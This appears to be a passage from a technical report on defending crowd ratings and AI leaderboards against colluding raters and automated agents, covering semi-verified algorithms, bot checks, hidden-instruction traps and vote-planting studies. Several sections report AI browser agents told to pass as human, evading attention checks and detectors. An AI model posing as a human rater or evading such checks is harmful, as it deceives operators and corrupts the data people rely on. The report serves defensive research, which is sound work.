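*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes a *semi-verified* setting, in which an operator has a small set of verified data and a large dataset of which an unknown share $\alpha$ is honest. The rest of the large dataset can be anything, including data from an attacker who knows exactly how honest raters behave.

An algorithm can't always identify the truth from the pooled data alone. If half of the data are honest and the other half look the same except for a large shift, two answers fit equally well. But the algorithm can often narrow the possibilities to a short list that includes a nearly correct answer. This works because dishonest data either resemble the honest data too closely to move the answer far or differ enough to form a separate cluster.

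Suppose 30% of raters are honest and two other blocs, B and C, make up 35% each. The table shows how each bloc votes on eight outputs.

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters (30%) | good | good | bad | bad | good | bad | good | bad |
| Bloc B (35%) | bad | good | good | bad | bad | bad | good | good |
| Bloc C (35%) | bad | bad | good | good | good | bad | bad | good |
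| Majority vote | bad | good | good | bad | good | bad | good | good |

The majority is wrong about outputs 1, 3 and 8. A trusted rater judges outputs 2 and 5 and calls both good. The rating of output 2 rules out bloc C and the rating of output 5 rules out bloc B, so the operator can use the honest raters' ratings for the other six. The majority was right about outputs 2 and 5, so comparing its ratings with the trusted ones would have revealed no problem.

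If a false bloc agrees with the honest raters on half of all outputs, each random trusted rating has a 50% chance of exposing it. With two false blocs, eight trusted ratings reduce the chance that either goes undetected to less than 1%. With 999 false blocs, 17 trusted ratings keep that chance below 1%. Charikar and colleagues state the general rule that choosing among $m$ candidate answers takes a number of verified data points proportional to $\log m$.

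A bloc is harder to expose if it votes honestly most of the time. If it lies about only 5% of the outputs, all from a model it wants to promote, the operator needs 90 random trusted ratings for a 99% chance of catching a lie. Believing this bloc would do little harm to a selection from the whole pool, but could decide that model's place in a ranking. To rank models, the operator therefore needs trusted ratings of every model's outputs, as with a control sample.

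For a plain average, the semi-verified approach is much weaker than a control sample. When a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is honest, and $\alpha$ is at most half, Charikar and colleagues' bound on the error of a mean is $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $\sigma$ describes the spread of the honest data. If a quarter of the raters are honest and star ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the bound is two stars. The average of 400 trusted ratings has a standard error of only 0.05 stars. Untrusted raters are more useful when each of them judges many outputs, because their voting patterns then separate the blocs.

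### An algorithm for selecting good outputs

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, apply the idea to ratings. Their model has $n$ raters, $m$ outputs and a manager, who acts as the trusted rater. At least a share $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable, which in the simplest version means that their ratings match the manager's on average and that they err independently. The others can do anything, including collude. The goal is to select the best outputs, a share $\beta$ of the total, so that their average quality is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the true best. (Quality runs from 0 to 1.)

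The main difficulty is that raters have little in common. If each rater judges 100 random outputs out of 100,000, two raters share an average of 0.1 outputs. If the manager judges 200, the average rater has seen 0.2 of them. The operator can't assess raters one at a time with so little overlap, so the algorithm uses the pattern of the whole pool:

1. The operator assigns outputs to raters at random and collects their ratings.
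2. For each rater, the algorithm estimates a full list of the best outputs, including ones that the rater never saw.
3. The manager rates a random sample of outputs after everyone else has finished.
4. The algorithm scores each rater's list against the manager's ratings and averages the $\alpha n$ best lists.
5. It draws a final selection at random, using these averages as probabilities, and draws again if the manager's ratings show that the selection is clearly worse than the average list.

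In step 2, let $A_{ij}$ be rater $i$'s rating of output $j$, with 0 for outputs the rater hasn't seen, and let $M_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, be the extent to which the output belongs on that rater's list. The algorithm maximises

$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} M_{ij}$$

under two limits:

$$\sum_j M_{ij} \le \beta m \;\text{ for each rater}, \qquad \|M\|_* \le \frac{2}{\alpha\varepsilon}\sqrt{\alpha\beta nm}$$

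The first limit caps the length of each list. Without it, a spammer who gave top ratings to half of the outputs would outweigh honest raters who gave them only to the best 10%. The second limit caps the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the table's singular values, which is low when most rows repeat a few patterns. Reliable raters should have roughly the same list, so they form one large cluster. At most $1/\alpha$ separate clusters can be that large, and the manager can use their own ratings to choose which one to believe.

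The manager is necessary when fewer than half of the raters are reliable. Dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' ratings but shuffle which output each rating went to. Both groups would then be equally consistent, and only outside information could show which group was reliable.

### How many ratings does the guarantee require?

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the manager and each rater have to provide this many ratings:

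$$\text{manager: } \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{each rater: } \frac{m}{n} \times \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4}$$

Suppose half of the raters are honest, half of the outputs are good, the operator allows 10% error, and there are as many raters as outputs. The manager then has to rate $1/(0.5 \times 0.01) = 200$ outputs, and each rater has to rate $1/(0.5 \times 0.125 \times 0.0001) = 160{,}000$ outputs.

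| Honest raters | Allowed error | Manager's ratings | Ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 50 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 10% | 200 | 160,000 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 | 2,500,000 |

If the number of raters grows along with the number of outputs, neither figure increases. The manager's 200 ratings would be enough for either 200,000 or a million outputs. They would take 10 to 17 hours if each took three to five minutes, as the expert checks of Arena votes did.

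Requiring 160,000 ratings from each rater is impractical. At ten seconds per rating, they would take one person 444 hours, or about eleven working weeks. The 9.2 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard would be enough for only about 58 such raters. If a pool had fewer than 160,000 outputs, no rater could reach that number.

These figures come from a guarantee against every possible attack, so an operator may need far fewer ratings against a real one. Steinhardt and colleagues think that fewer ratings per rater could be enough. They suggest a formula that would give about 200 per rater in the example, ignoring its logarithm, but they haven't proved it. The number of ratings the manager must make is already close to the minimum.

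The result is useful to operators because the number of trusted ratings doesn't have to grow with the pool. Some operators can also assess accounts in groups, for example by sign-up date. A group of 1,000 accounts that each rated 100 of 100,000 outputs would have about 200 ratings in total on the 200 outputs the manager rated. The group's rate of agreement with the manager would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points. If honest accounts agree with the manager 80% of the time and accounts that ignore quality agree 50% of the time, that error is small enough to tell an honest group from a dishonest one. A mixed group's agreement rate would be between the two.

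### When does the pool contain no information?

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, study how small the honest minority can be. Each rater gives a yes/no verdict on $r$ random outputs, and honest raters are wrong about each with probability $p$. With enough raters and a fixed number of trusted verdicts, an operator can recover the truth about nearly all outputs if the honest share satisfies

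$$\alpha > \frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}$$

| Ratings per rater | Honest raters never err | They err 10% of the time | They err 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 39% |
| 3 | 13% | 17% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

To see why, suppose that each rater judges two outputs and that 30% of raters are honest and never err. Then at least 30% of the many raters who judged both output X and output Y gave the true pair of verdicts. At most 25% can have given the least common of the four possible pairs, so the operator can rule out at least that pair. If it is "X good, Y bad", then Y must be good if X is.

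Every pair of outputs provides a rule like this, so for any output, one of its two possible verdicts would settle at least half of the others. The algorithm first assumes that every output has the opposite verdict and checks this against trusted ratings of randomly chosen outputs. If the ratings all agree, the assumption is correct for nearly every output. If one disagrees, that output's verdict settles at least half of the others, and the algorithm repeats the process with the outputs that remain.

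If exactly 25% of raters are honest, the other 75% can split evenly among the three false pairs. All four pairs are then equally common whatever the truth is, so the pool contains no information about which pair is true. More raters or a better algorithm could not help, and the operator would have to rely on trusted ratings alone.

With one rating per rater, the threshold is 50%, as for a majority vote. This is a problem for open websites where many visitors vote only once. The thresholds for larger numbers of ratings are also hard to use in practice, because the method needs many raters for every possible set of $r$ outputs. A pool of 1,000 outputs has 499,500 pairs. Distinguishing a share of 30% from 25% requires about 300 raters per pair, or about 150 million in total. Meister and Valiant require more than $n^r$ raters, where $n$ is now the number of outputs, so with ten ratings per rater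 this pool would need more than $10^{30}$ raters.

### Removing raters who were wrong

An operator can use fewer trusted ratings by requesting them only when many raters disagree with the majority. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters are honest and never err, and that all 100 judge each output. If fewer than 30 disagree with the majority, the majority must be right, because the honest raters all vote the same way and there are too many of them to be in the minority. If 30 or more disagree, the operator asks a trusted rater and removes everyone who was wrong.

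Each such check removes at least 30 of the 70 dishonest raters. After two checks, at most ten are left, too few to outvote the honest ones. So two trusted ratings are enough for any number of outputs. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2017) proves a limit of $2/\alpha$ trusted labels, or about seven in this example, for learning a classification rule when each rater labels only a few examples.

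The approach depends heavily on honest raters being perfect. If they err 10% of the time, each check also removes a tenth of them. An attacker who keeps opening new accounts can force repeated checks, and after ten of them only about 35% of the original honest raters would remain. An operator could wait for repeated errors before removing a rater, but would then need more trusted ratings. Later work in the semi-verified setting allows the honest minority to make random mistakes.

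Trusted ratings collected this way can't double as a control sample for the average, because the operator didn't choose the outputs at random.

### What counts as honest when tastes differ?

In these models, a rater is reliable if their judgments match the trusted rater's, and sincerity doesn't matter. Steinhardt and colleagues allow reliable raters to be harsher or more lenient than the manager, but they must rank outputs in roughly the same order. Formally, if the manager's rating $r^*_j$ of one output is higher than the rating $r^*_{k}$ of another, then rater $i$'s expected ratings $A^*$ must satisfy

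$$r^*_j - r^*_{k} \le L\,(A^*_{ij} - A^*_{ik}) + \varepsilon_0$$

with a small $\varepsilon_0$. A rater who matches the manager on average has an $L$ of 1. If the manager's ratings are yes/no and a rater matches them only 60% of the time, $L$ is 5. The guaranteed error is proportional to $L+1$, so it is three times as large for such raters. Returning to the original error would take 9 times as many ratings from the manager and 81 times as many from each rater.

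A rater who prefers short answers will count as unreliable if the manager prefers long ones. If a company selects training examples this way, those examples will reflect the manager's taste, even if most users sincerely disagree.

Meister and Valiant use this property. Their "data prism" would recover one group's preferences from a mixed dataset that doesn't record who belongs to that group. In their example, a company has customers' ratings of many products and wants to know what students like. It hires some students to rate a few random products, then uses their ratings to find the matching pattern in the old data. An AI company could in principle do the same for nurses or lawyers. But the method works even if the other users are honest, so an operator can't use it to determine whether the people it ignores are attackers or customers with different needs.

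If the trusted raters have a blind spot, their ratings will favour a bloc of raters who share it. The guarantee also assumes that honest raters err independently, so it doesn't cover mistakes they have in common.

### Assignments, controls and new accounts

The proofs also require the operator to assign outputs to raters at random. Arena's voters mostly judge answers to their own prompts, and attackers on a review site can choose to concentrate on a few products. To meet the requirement, an operator would have to show visitors randomly chosen outputs from a common set.

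As with a control sample, raters must not be able to tell which outputs the trusted raters will judge. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore have the manager rate last. An operator that removes raters while ratings are still coming in is more vulnerable, because attackers can learn from which of their accounts are removed.

The honest share $\alpha$ is measured in accounts, so an attacker may be able to lower it easily by opening more of them. If 1,000 honest raters face 1,000 false accounts, $\alpha$ is 50%. If the attacker opens another 98,000, $\alpha$ falls to 1%, and the factor $1/\alpha^3$ in the raters' load grows 125,000-fold. Trusted ratings therefore don't replace checks that each person has only one account.

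### Tests on real ratings

Steinhardt and colleagues give proofs but no experiments, as do Meister and Valiant. No one seems to have published an implementation of either method on real ratings of AI outputs.

The closest test is probably by Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*. They used 17 public datasets of crowd labels and corrupted randomly chosen workers themselves. Their method has no trusted labels and works from how often workers agree. For yes/no questions, if two workers err independently and are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is

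$$(2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

A worker who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 80% of the time should therefore score $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, which means agreeing on 74% of questions. Each of a worker's colleagues provides an estimate of that worker's skill. The method discards the highest and lowest of these estimates and averages the others, so a few corrupted colleagues have little influence. It repeats this process until the skill estimates stop changing.

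Ma and Olshevsky's method had the lowest error on 16 of the 17 datasets once they contained corrupted workers. The exception was a dataset whose ordinary workers seemed unreliable. On several large datasets, the method coped with about half of the workers being corrupted. This is much better than the theory guarantees, which is success only up to about 16% corrupted workers in a pool the size of the world's population. The bounds for the semi-verified methods may be similarly pessimistic. But the researchers designed the attacks themselves, and a real attacker could adapt to the method.

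*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated a pool of 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts, then added up to 40 adversaries. The best methods stayed accurate until adversaries made up about 35% of the pool. A weighted majority vote lost accuracy fastest and became worse than a plain majority vote at around 30%. Adversaries never exceeded 47% of the pool, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when most workers are adversaries. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) groups workers by the structure of their answers to find adversaries, and tests this on synthetic and real data.

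An operator with a control sample could run the missing experiment on its own pool of raters. It could replace the votes of 60% of its accounts with fake votes that follow two or three voting plans, then count how many trusted ratings it takes to recover the outputs the original raters selected.

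## How can automated raters be detected?

An operator that recognises automated raters can block them or give their ratings less weight. How well this works depends on the kind of automation and on what a rater has to submit.

A *script* follows fixed rules and votes without understanding the answers. A *browser agent* is an AI system that does the whole task by itself, including reading the page, clicking and typing. People who copy the task into a chatbot and paste back its answer aren't automated raters in the strict sense, but their ratings may still come from a program.

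| | Traces in a one-click vote | Further traces in a rating with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Very short or regular intervals, choices unrelated to the answers | Repeated, empty or off-topic text |
| Person with a chatbot | Copied answers, time spent in another tab | Pasted text in a chatbot's style |
| Browser agent | Unusual clicks, reactions to text that people can't see | Text that appears without normal typing |

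One-click votes provide little evidence of automation. Someone who asks a chatbot which answer is better may copy text and pause before voting, but so may a careful voter who looks up a fact. Most of the evidence on detection comes from paid surveys with written answers, so detection rates for votes are probably lower.

### Agents that pass attention checks

Attention checks and known-answer questions catch many scripts, but passing them no longer shows that a rater is human. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. The agent also fitted its answers to the background it was assigned. It named 95.5% of US state capitals correctly when assigned a postgraduate degree, but only 30% when assigned no high-school diploma. When a question asked people and AI models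 to answer differently, it always gave the answer meant for people.

Known-answer questions can even give agents extra influence. Under the log-odds formula for reliable raters, an agent that was right 99.8% of the time would get a weight of 6.2, almost the combined weight of three people who are each right 90% of the time.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood showed what an agent can do but not how many agents take surveys. They add that to earn money on a managed platform, an agent would need a believable account history and would have to get past the platform's checks on devices and unusual activity. This argument applies less to a website that takes votes from any visitor, because it has no account histories to check. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the agent's code. One of them works for Prolific, another used to advise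 it, and the journal rejected their reply.

### Copying and pasting

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for signs of AI use among 250 people who took a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recruited participants through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Their software recorded keystrokes, copying, pasting, mouse activity and switches between browser tabs.

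About 31% of participants copied or pasted something at least once, so a single event meant little. Xu and Malkin therefore suspected AI use only if people met one of three conditions:

- They copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere.
- They pasted text at least once for every written question.
- They said that they had used AI.

| Platform | Version of the survey | People | Suspected AI use |
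|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes | 49 | 84% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27% |

The differences between the Prolific groups could be due to chance. The last figure is a separate estimate because the copy-and-paste rules couldn't work in that group. Disabling copying and pasting seems to have reduced AI use, but 29% of the answers were then irrelevant or just said "yes" or "no".

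The next table compares the 46 suspected AI users in the first four groups with the other 153 participants. The tab-switching figures are derived from the accuracy scores that Xu and Malkin report.

| Signal | Suspected AI users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Switched tabs at least once per written question | 52% | 12% |
| Chose a scientist as their ideal dinner guest | 35% | 1% |
| Used more than one word for the shape of a red ball | 41% | 6% |
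| Passed a reading comprehension question | 67% | 91% |
| Median time for the survey | 10.1 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| Average number of mouse clicks | 72 | 69 |

Tab switching was a weak signal because it classified 80% of participants correctly, while flagging nobody would have reached 77%. The dinner question looks much better, but it may be weaker in a new survey because Xu and Malkin noticed the pattern in the same data used to evaluate it. They also had no independent proof of who had used AI, so the table shows how well the signals agree with their three conditions, not how well they identify AI use.

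The comprehension question was multiple choice, and current chatbots answer it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that people who pasted AI text into the written questions clicked through the others without reading. If raters do the same, a pasted reason may come with a careless vote instead of an AI's vote. A rater can also choose carefully and use a chatbot only to polish the explanation. Pasted text alone therefore can't show how the rater chose.

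### Timing, network and device data

Many researchers treat unusual speed as a warning sign of AI use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly from language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had seen AI use. Of those 44, 64% cited unusually fast completion as a sign, and the same share cited an AI-like style.

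A minimum response time can remove scripts and people who don't read, as it did in Huang and colleagues' arena, but it does little against someone who waits for a chatbot's reply. The suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study were, if anything, slower than everyone else.

Comparing network addresses across accounts can show that many of them use the same connection. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants in Xu and Malkin's standard survey had closely related addresses, compared with none on Prolific. This may point to coordination, but flatmates or colleagues can also share a connection, so a shared address alone is weak evidence against any one person.

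Commercial bot detectors combine such data into a score. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, scores each visit from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person). Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, used it in a study on Prolific alongside an instruction that software could read but people could not see. Sixteen participants followed the hidden instruction, but only two of them had low reCAPTCHA scores. If each check had caught 90% of the same automated raters, both would have caught at least 80% of them. So at least one check missed many automated raters or flagged people by mistake, or the two checks caught different kinds of automated raters.

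### Written reasons

Text gives an operator more evidence, but a single short text is hard to judge. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data*, a review of fraud in health surveys, cites a test in which people recognised AI-written texts only 40% of the time. Xu and Malkin's two human judges did better, perhaps because few participants tried to hide their AI use. Of the participants they suspected, 80% also met the copy-and-paste or self-report conditions.

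Xu and Malkin cite research that found automatic text classifiers unreliable in realistic settings, especially on short texts, and the explanation for a rating may be a single sentence. Only five of the 44 researchers who had seen AI use relied on such classifiers.

Comparing many texts is more promising. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI answers were longer than the others (a median of 31 words versus 12) and more alike in meaning (an average similarity of 0.54 versus 0.35, where 1 means identical). An operator can notice this similarity across a pool of answers even when no single answer looks suspicious.

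### Browser agents

In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three commercial browser agents, from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, on three versions of their survey. They made 270 attempts, giving the agents different instructions, and the agents completed the survey in 63 of them. Google's agent refused every time. Anthropic's completed the survey in 35 of its 90 attempts, but in none of the 30 where the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's completed it in 28 of 90, including seven of its 30 attempts with that request. Telling the agents to avoid detection made them complete fewer surveys.

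Asking about AI use worked surprisingly well, as agents reported it in 61 of the 63 completed surveys. Perplexity's agent also left paste events, while text from Anthropic's agent appeared without any normal keyboard activity.

By contrast, agents instructed to pass as human disclosed AI use in only about 20 of 360 survey runs in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026). The study had nine agents each complete the survey 40 times in January and February 2026. A question about AI use may therefore catch people who casually hand a task to an agent, but few who have prepared a false identity for it.

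Three of the nine agents were fully open, combining a downloadable AI model with free software, and ran on the researchers' own computer. Two combined free software with a commercial model, and four were entirely commercial. Apart from the computer, the open agents' only cost was electricity, while the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. Human participants had received £0.75 for the same survey, so price alone may not stop people from using agents.

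No single check caught all nine agents:

| Check | Three open agents | Two mixed agents | Four commercial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's bot detector | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 8–30% | 0% | 0%, 60%, 100%, 100% |
| Attempts to paste | 0% | 0% | 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% |
| Most effective hidden instruction | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Together, the last three checks would have caught all 360 runs, because each commercial agent always failed either reCAPTCHA or the paste check. But this combination is easy to choose after seeing the results, and it has no reported false-alarm rate for people.

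Response time again did not reliably distinguish agents from people. The fastest agent typically took 69 seconds and the slowest more than ten minutes. The open agents' response times were closer to people's than the commercial agents' were.

Rilla and colleagues compared the agents with 3,242 people and concluded that written answers separated the two groups best. The median distance between an agent's average text and the human average was 21 for open agents and 16 for commercial ones, far above the distances for timing or multiple-choice answers. But this comparison is biased towards text, because the text distance combines 1,024 numbers that describe meaning, whereas a response time is one number. A difference of half a standard deviation in each of the 1,024 gives a distance of $0.5 \times \sqrt{1{,}024} = 16$. Chance alone would put a group of 40 people about 5 from the average, so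 the texts differed clearly as groups, but the distances don't show how many individual answers a classifier would recognise.

### Repeated and known pairs

Repeated pairs can expose scripts as well as careless people in one-click votes. Suppose raters see 20 pairs of answers twice and have to make the same choice on at least 14. This check would catch 94% of scripts that click at random, but it would also flag 9% of people who repeat 80% of their choices. It takes 40 votes per rater, more than most Arena sessions contain, and AI agents would probably pass.

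Pairs of answers on which people and AI models usually disagree could help detect AI agents. Suppose 20% of verified raters but 90% of AI agents choose answer B in each of these pairs. Each choice of B would then multiply the odds that the rater is an agent by 4.5. If 1% of raters are agents, three such choices would raise the probability to 48%, assuming the choices are independent. Such a test could mistake people with unusual tastes for agents, and the operator would have to update the pairs as AI models change.

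### False alarms among verified people

An operator has to try a check on real people to know what a failure means. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested 12 checks on 211 people who took a survey in person. More than 16% of these people failed some of the checks, which would have made a human crowd appear to contain many bots.

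The researchers kept the five best checks: typing patterns, questions that reveal AI models' unusual abilities, two kinds of hidden instruction, and reCAPTCHA. Three commercial agents given simple instructions to avoid detection failed at least one check in every run, while 2.4% of the people did. That 2.4% was five people, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

Typing patterns worked best. On their own, they flagged all of these agents and none of the people, but they can't be used for one-click votes, which involve no typing.

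Agents were harder to detect when a person helped them. One commercial agent failed at least one check in only 67% of such runs, although a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure. An expert who knew all the checks built an agent that passed the four it attempted. The expert left out reCAPTCHA to respect browsers' terms of use. This agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, far more than the $1 that participants earned.

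That cost protects surveys better than leaderboards, because someone promoting an AI model doesn't need to earn it back from the rating task. At $6.23 each, 50 planted votes would cost about $310, and a vote takes less time than a whole survey. Keeping the checks secret and changing them often would make planting votes harder.

### How common are automated raters?

Zhang and colleagues used the five checks on seven online platforms. The share of participants who failed at least one ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. If the checks catch every automated participant and wrongly flag 2.4% of humans, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives estimates of 4% and 40% for the automated share. The Prolific figure could be due to chance, as the samples were small. Both estimates may also be too high, because people at home can look up or paste answers more easily than people in the supervised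 sample could.

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) found far fewer agents among 5,200 participants from ten platforms. Their main check flagged 11% to 16% of participants on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. The flagged participants looked more like old-fashioned scripts than AI agents. Differences in how careful people were across platforms affected data quality much more than agents did.

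In a pilot test, this check caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Because the test included only 124 people, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%, so the low figures outside Mechanical Turk could consist entirely of false alarms. Prolific developed the check and funded the study. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't made the check available to them.

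The three estimates for Mechanical Turk (84%, 41% and 11% to 16%) differ partly because they measure different things. Xu and Malkin looked for any AI help with written answers, while Gordon and colleagues looked for programs that completed the survey. Zhang and colleagues also looked for agents, but some people who paste text would fail their checks. None of these figures applies directly to an open leaderboard, where visitors vote without pay and attackers may have other motives.

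### What does a flag mean?

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms if automated raters are rare. If a share $\pi$ of raters is automated, and the check flags a share $d$ of them and a share $f$ of people, the probability that a flagged rater is automated is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a check catches 90% of automated raters and wrongly flags 5% of people. If 100 of 1,000 raters are automated, it flags 90 of them and 45 people, so two thirds of the flagged raters are automated. If only 10 of the 1,000 are automated, it flags 9 of them and about 50 people, so 15% of the flagged raters are automated.

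| Automated raters in the pool | Share of flags that are correct (90% detection, 5% false alarms) | Share of flags that are correct (100% detection, 2.4% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 82% |
| 5% | 49% | 69% |
| 1% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4% |

Requiring raters to fail two checks before flagging them helps if the checks make independent mistakes. With two checks of the first kind and 1% automated raters, 77% of the raters who fail both are automated, though detection falls from 90% to 81%. But mistakes are often related. For example, a person with an unusual browser setup may fail several technical checks for the same reason.

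### Weighting instead of excluding

An operator can weight each rater by the probability that they are a person instead of removing everyone who fails a check. If 1% of raters are automated, a rater who fails the check is still 85% likely to be a person and gets a weight of 0.85. If 10% are automated, the weight falls to 0.33. Weighting also avoids a sharp cutoff, where a rater with a 49% chance of being automated would count fully and one with a 51% chance would be excluded.

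Excluding raters can introduce its own bias if the check flags some groups more often than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 honest raters write in a second language, and 40% of them prefer model A, compared with 60% of the rest. The true share preferring A is 58%. The check catches 90% of automated raters, but it also wrongly flags 32% of the second-language writers and 2% of the other honest raters, or 5% of honest raters overall.

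| Automated raters | Their votes | No correction | Flagged raters excluded | Raters weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Random | 57.9% | 58.6% | 58.0% |
| 1% | All for A | 58.4% | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| 10% | Random | 57.2% | 58.5% | 58.0% |
| 10% | All for A | 62.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

With 1% automated raters, excluding the flagged raters is worse than doing nothing, because it removes nearly a third of the second-language writers. The resulting error of 0.6 percentage points is about 4 points on Arena's scale, more than half the gap between first and second place. Weighting does better than exclusion in the first three cases, partly because random votes happen to offset its remaining error. Exclusion does better in the last case, where many automated raters share a goal.

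Weighting also requires an estimate of how common automated raters are. When the votes are pairwise and the automated raters are scripts that choose at random, an operator can instead include each rater's probability of being automated in the Bradley-Terry fit as $\varepsilon$, the chance that a vote is a coin flip.

### Measuring contamination without naming accounts

An operator can estimate the share of automated votes in a pool without deciding which accounts are automated. For example, it can show each voter one pair in which one answer is plainly off-topic. If verified raters choose the right answer 98% of the time and random scripts 50% of the time, a pool in which a share $c$ of votes comes from scripts will choose it with probability

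$$0.98\,(1-c) + 0.50\,c$$

An operator can estimate the share of votes cast at random, $c$, by showing voters test pairs in which one answer is off-topic. If verified people choose the right answer 98% of the time and random votes are right 50% of the time, a pool that is right 93.2% of the time has $c = (0.98-0.932)/0.48 = 10\%$. With 1,000 test votes, the standard error of $c$ is about 1.7 percentage points. One test pair per voter is enough, so this works even for short sessions. However, careless people can produce the same result as automated random voting, and AI agents would recognise the off-topic answer. To estimate the share of agents, the operator would have to use pairs on which agents and verified people make different choices.

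A comparison with verified raters can also show how much contamination affects the results. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. Ratings averaged 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people who took the survey in person. This difference was enough to show that something was wrong, without any information about individual accounts. Excluding participants who had failed a check lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

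*Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys* found that suspected bots and probable humans answered 55 of 59 questions differently. The suspected bots also left fewer questions unanswered (5% compared with 13%), so a pool with unusually complete answers may be worth checking. But verified and unverified people can also differ in age or taste, so comparing their answers is informative only if the groups have similar backgrounds.

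### Costs for honest raters

Strict screening can remove a large part of a pool. In Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, 82% of 11,114 participants passed a set of trap questions, 52% passed a commercial screening system, and 36% matched a record in a voter file. Many of those without a match may be real adults who aren't registered to vote or gave an old address.

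Wrongly flagging workers can also cost them money. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 39% of the 44 researchers who had seen AI use had rejected submissions, 39% had blocked workers, and 16% had withheld payment. These researchers identified AI use mainly by style and speed, so some of the workers they penalized had probably not used AI. An operator could reduce the harm by giving suspicious ratings less weight while still paying for them, and by letting people appeal.

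Some groups face a higher risk of false alarms. People who write in a second language may use a chatbot only to translate or correct their own writing. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman reports that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and took surveys for money. Their answers may be useless, but a bot detector would wrongly attribute them to automation. People who use dictation or screen readers may also produce unusual typing and clicking patterns. An operator should measure false alarms separately for such groups. With 200 verified people in a group, a false-alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

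Detection also requires data that people may not want to share. Xu and Malkin's software recorded one participant pasting the words "Ask ChatGPT", a label from the chatbot's website, and deleting them before submitting the answer. It would also record a private remark that someone typed and then deleted. Xu and Malkin told participants about the recording in advance and advise other researchers to do the same. An operator could also avoid keeping what people typed by storing only the number of words copied and pasted, which is enough for a rule much like theirs.

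## How can coordinated raters be detected?

One vote from a coordinated rater usually looks like any other. If models A and B are evenly matched, half of all honest voters choose A, so a single vote for A doesn't suggest coordination. But suppose 50 accounts, all opened on the same afternoon, each vote once on this pair and all choose A. The probability of that happening by chance is $0.5^{50}$, less than one in a quadrillion. An operator can therefore detect coordination only by looking at many votes together, either from one account or across accounts.

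The operator has to choose which group of accounts to test using something unrelated to their votes, such as sign-up date. If 1,000 honest votes on the same pair of outputs split about evenly, anyone who searches for 50 accounts that agree will find them.

### How many planted votes change a ranking?

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated vote planting on a copy of Arena's data with 1.67 million votes. They assumed the attacker recognises the promoted model's answers 95% of the time. The simulation left out bot protection, rate limits and the detection of malicious users, all of which the real website had.

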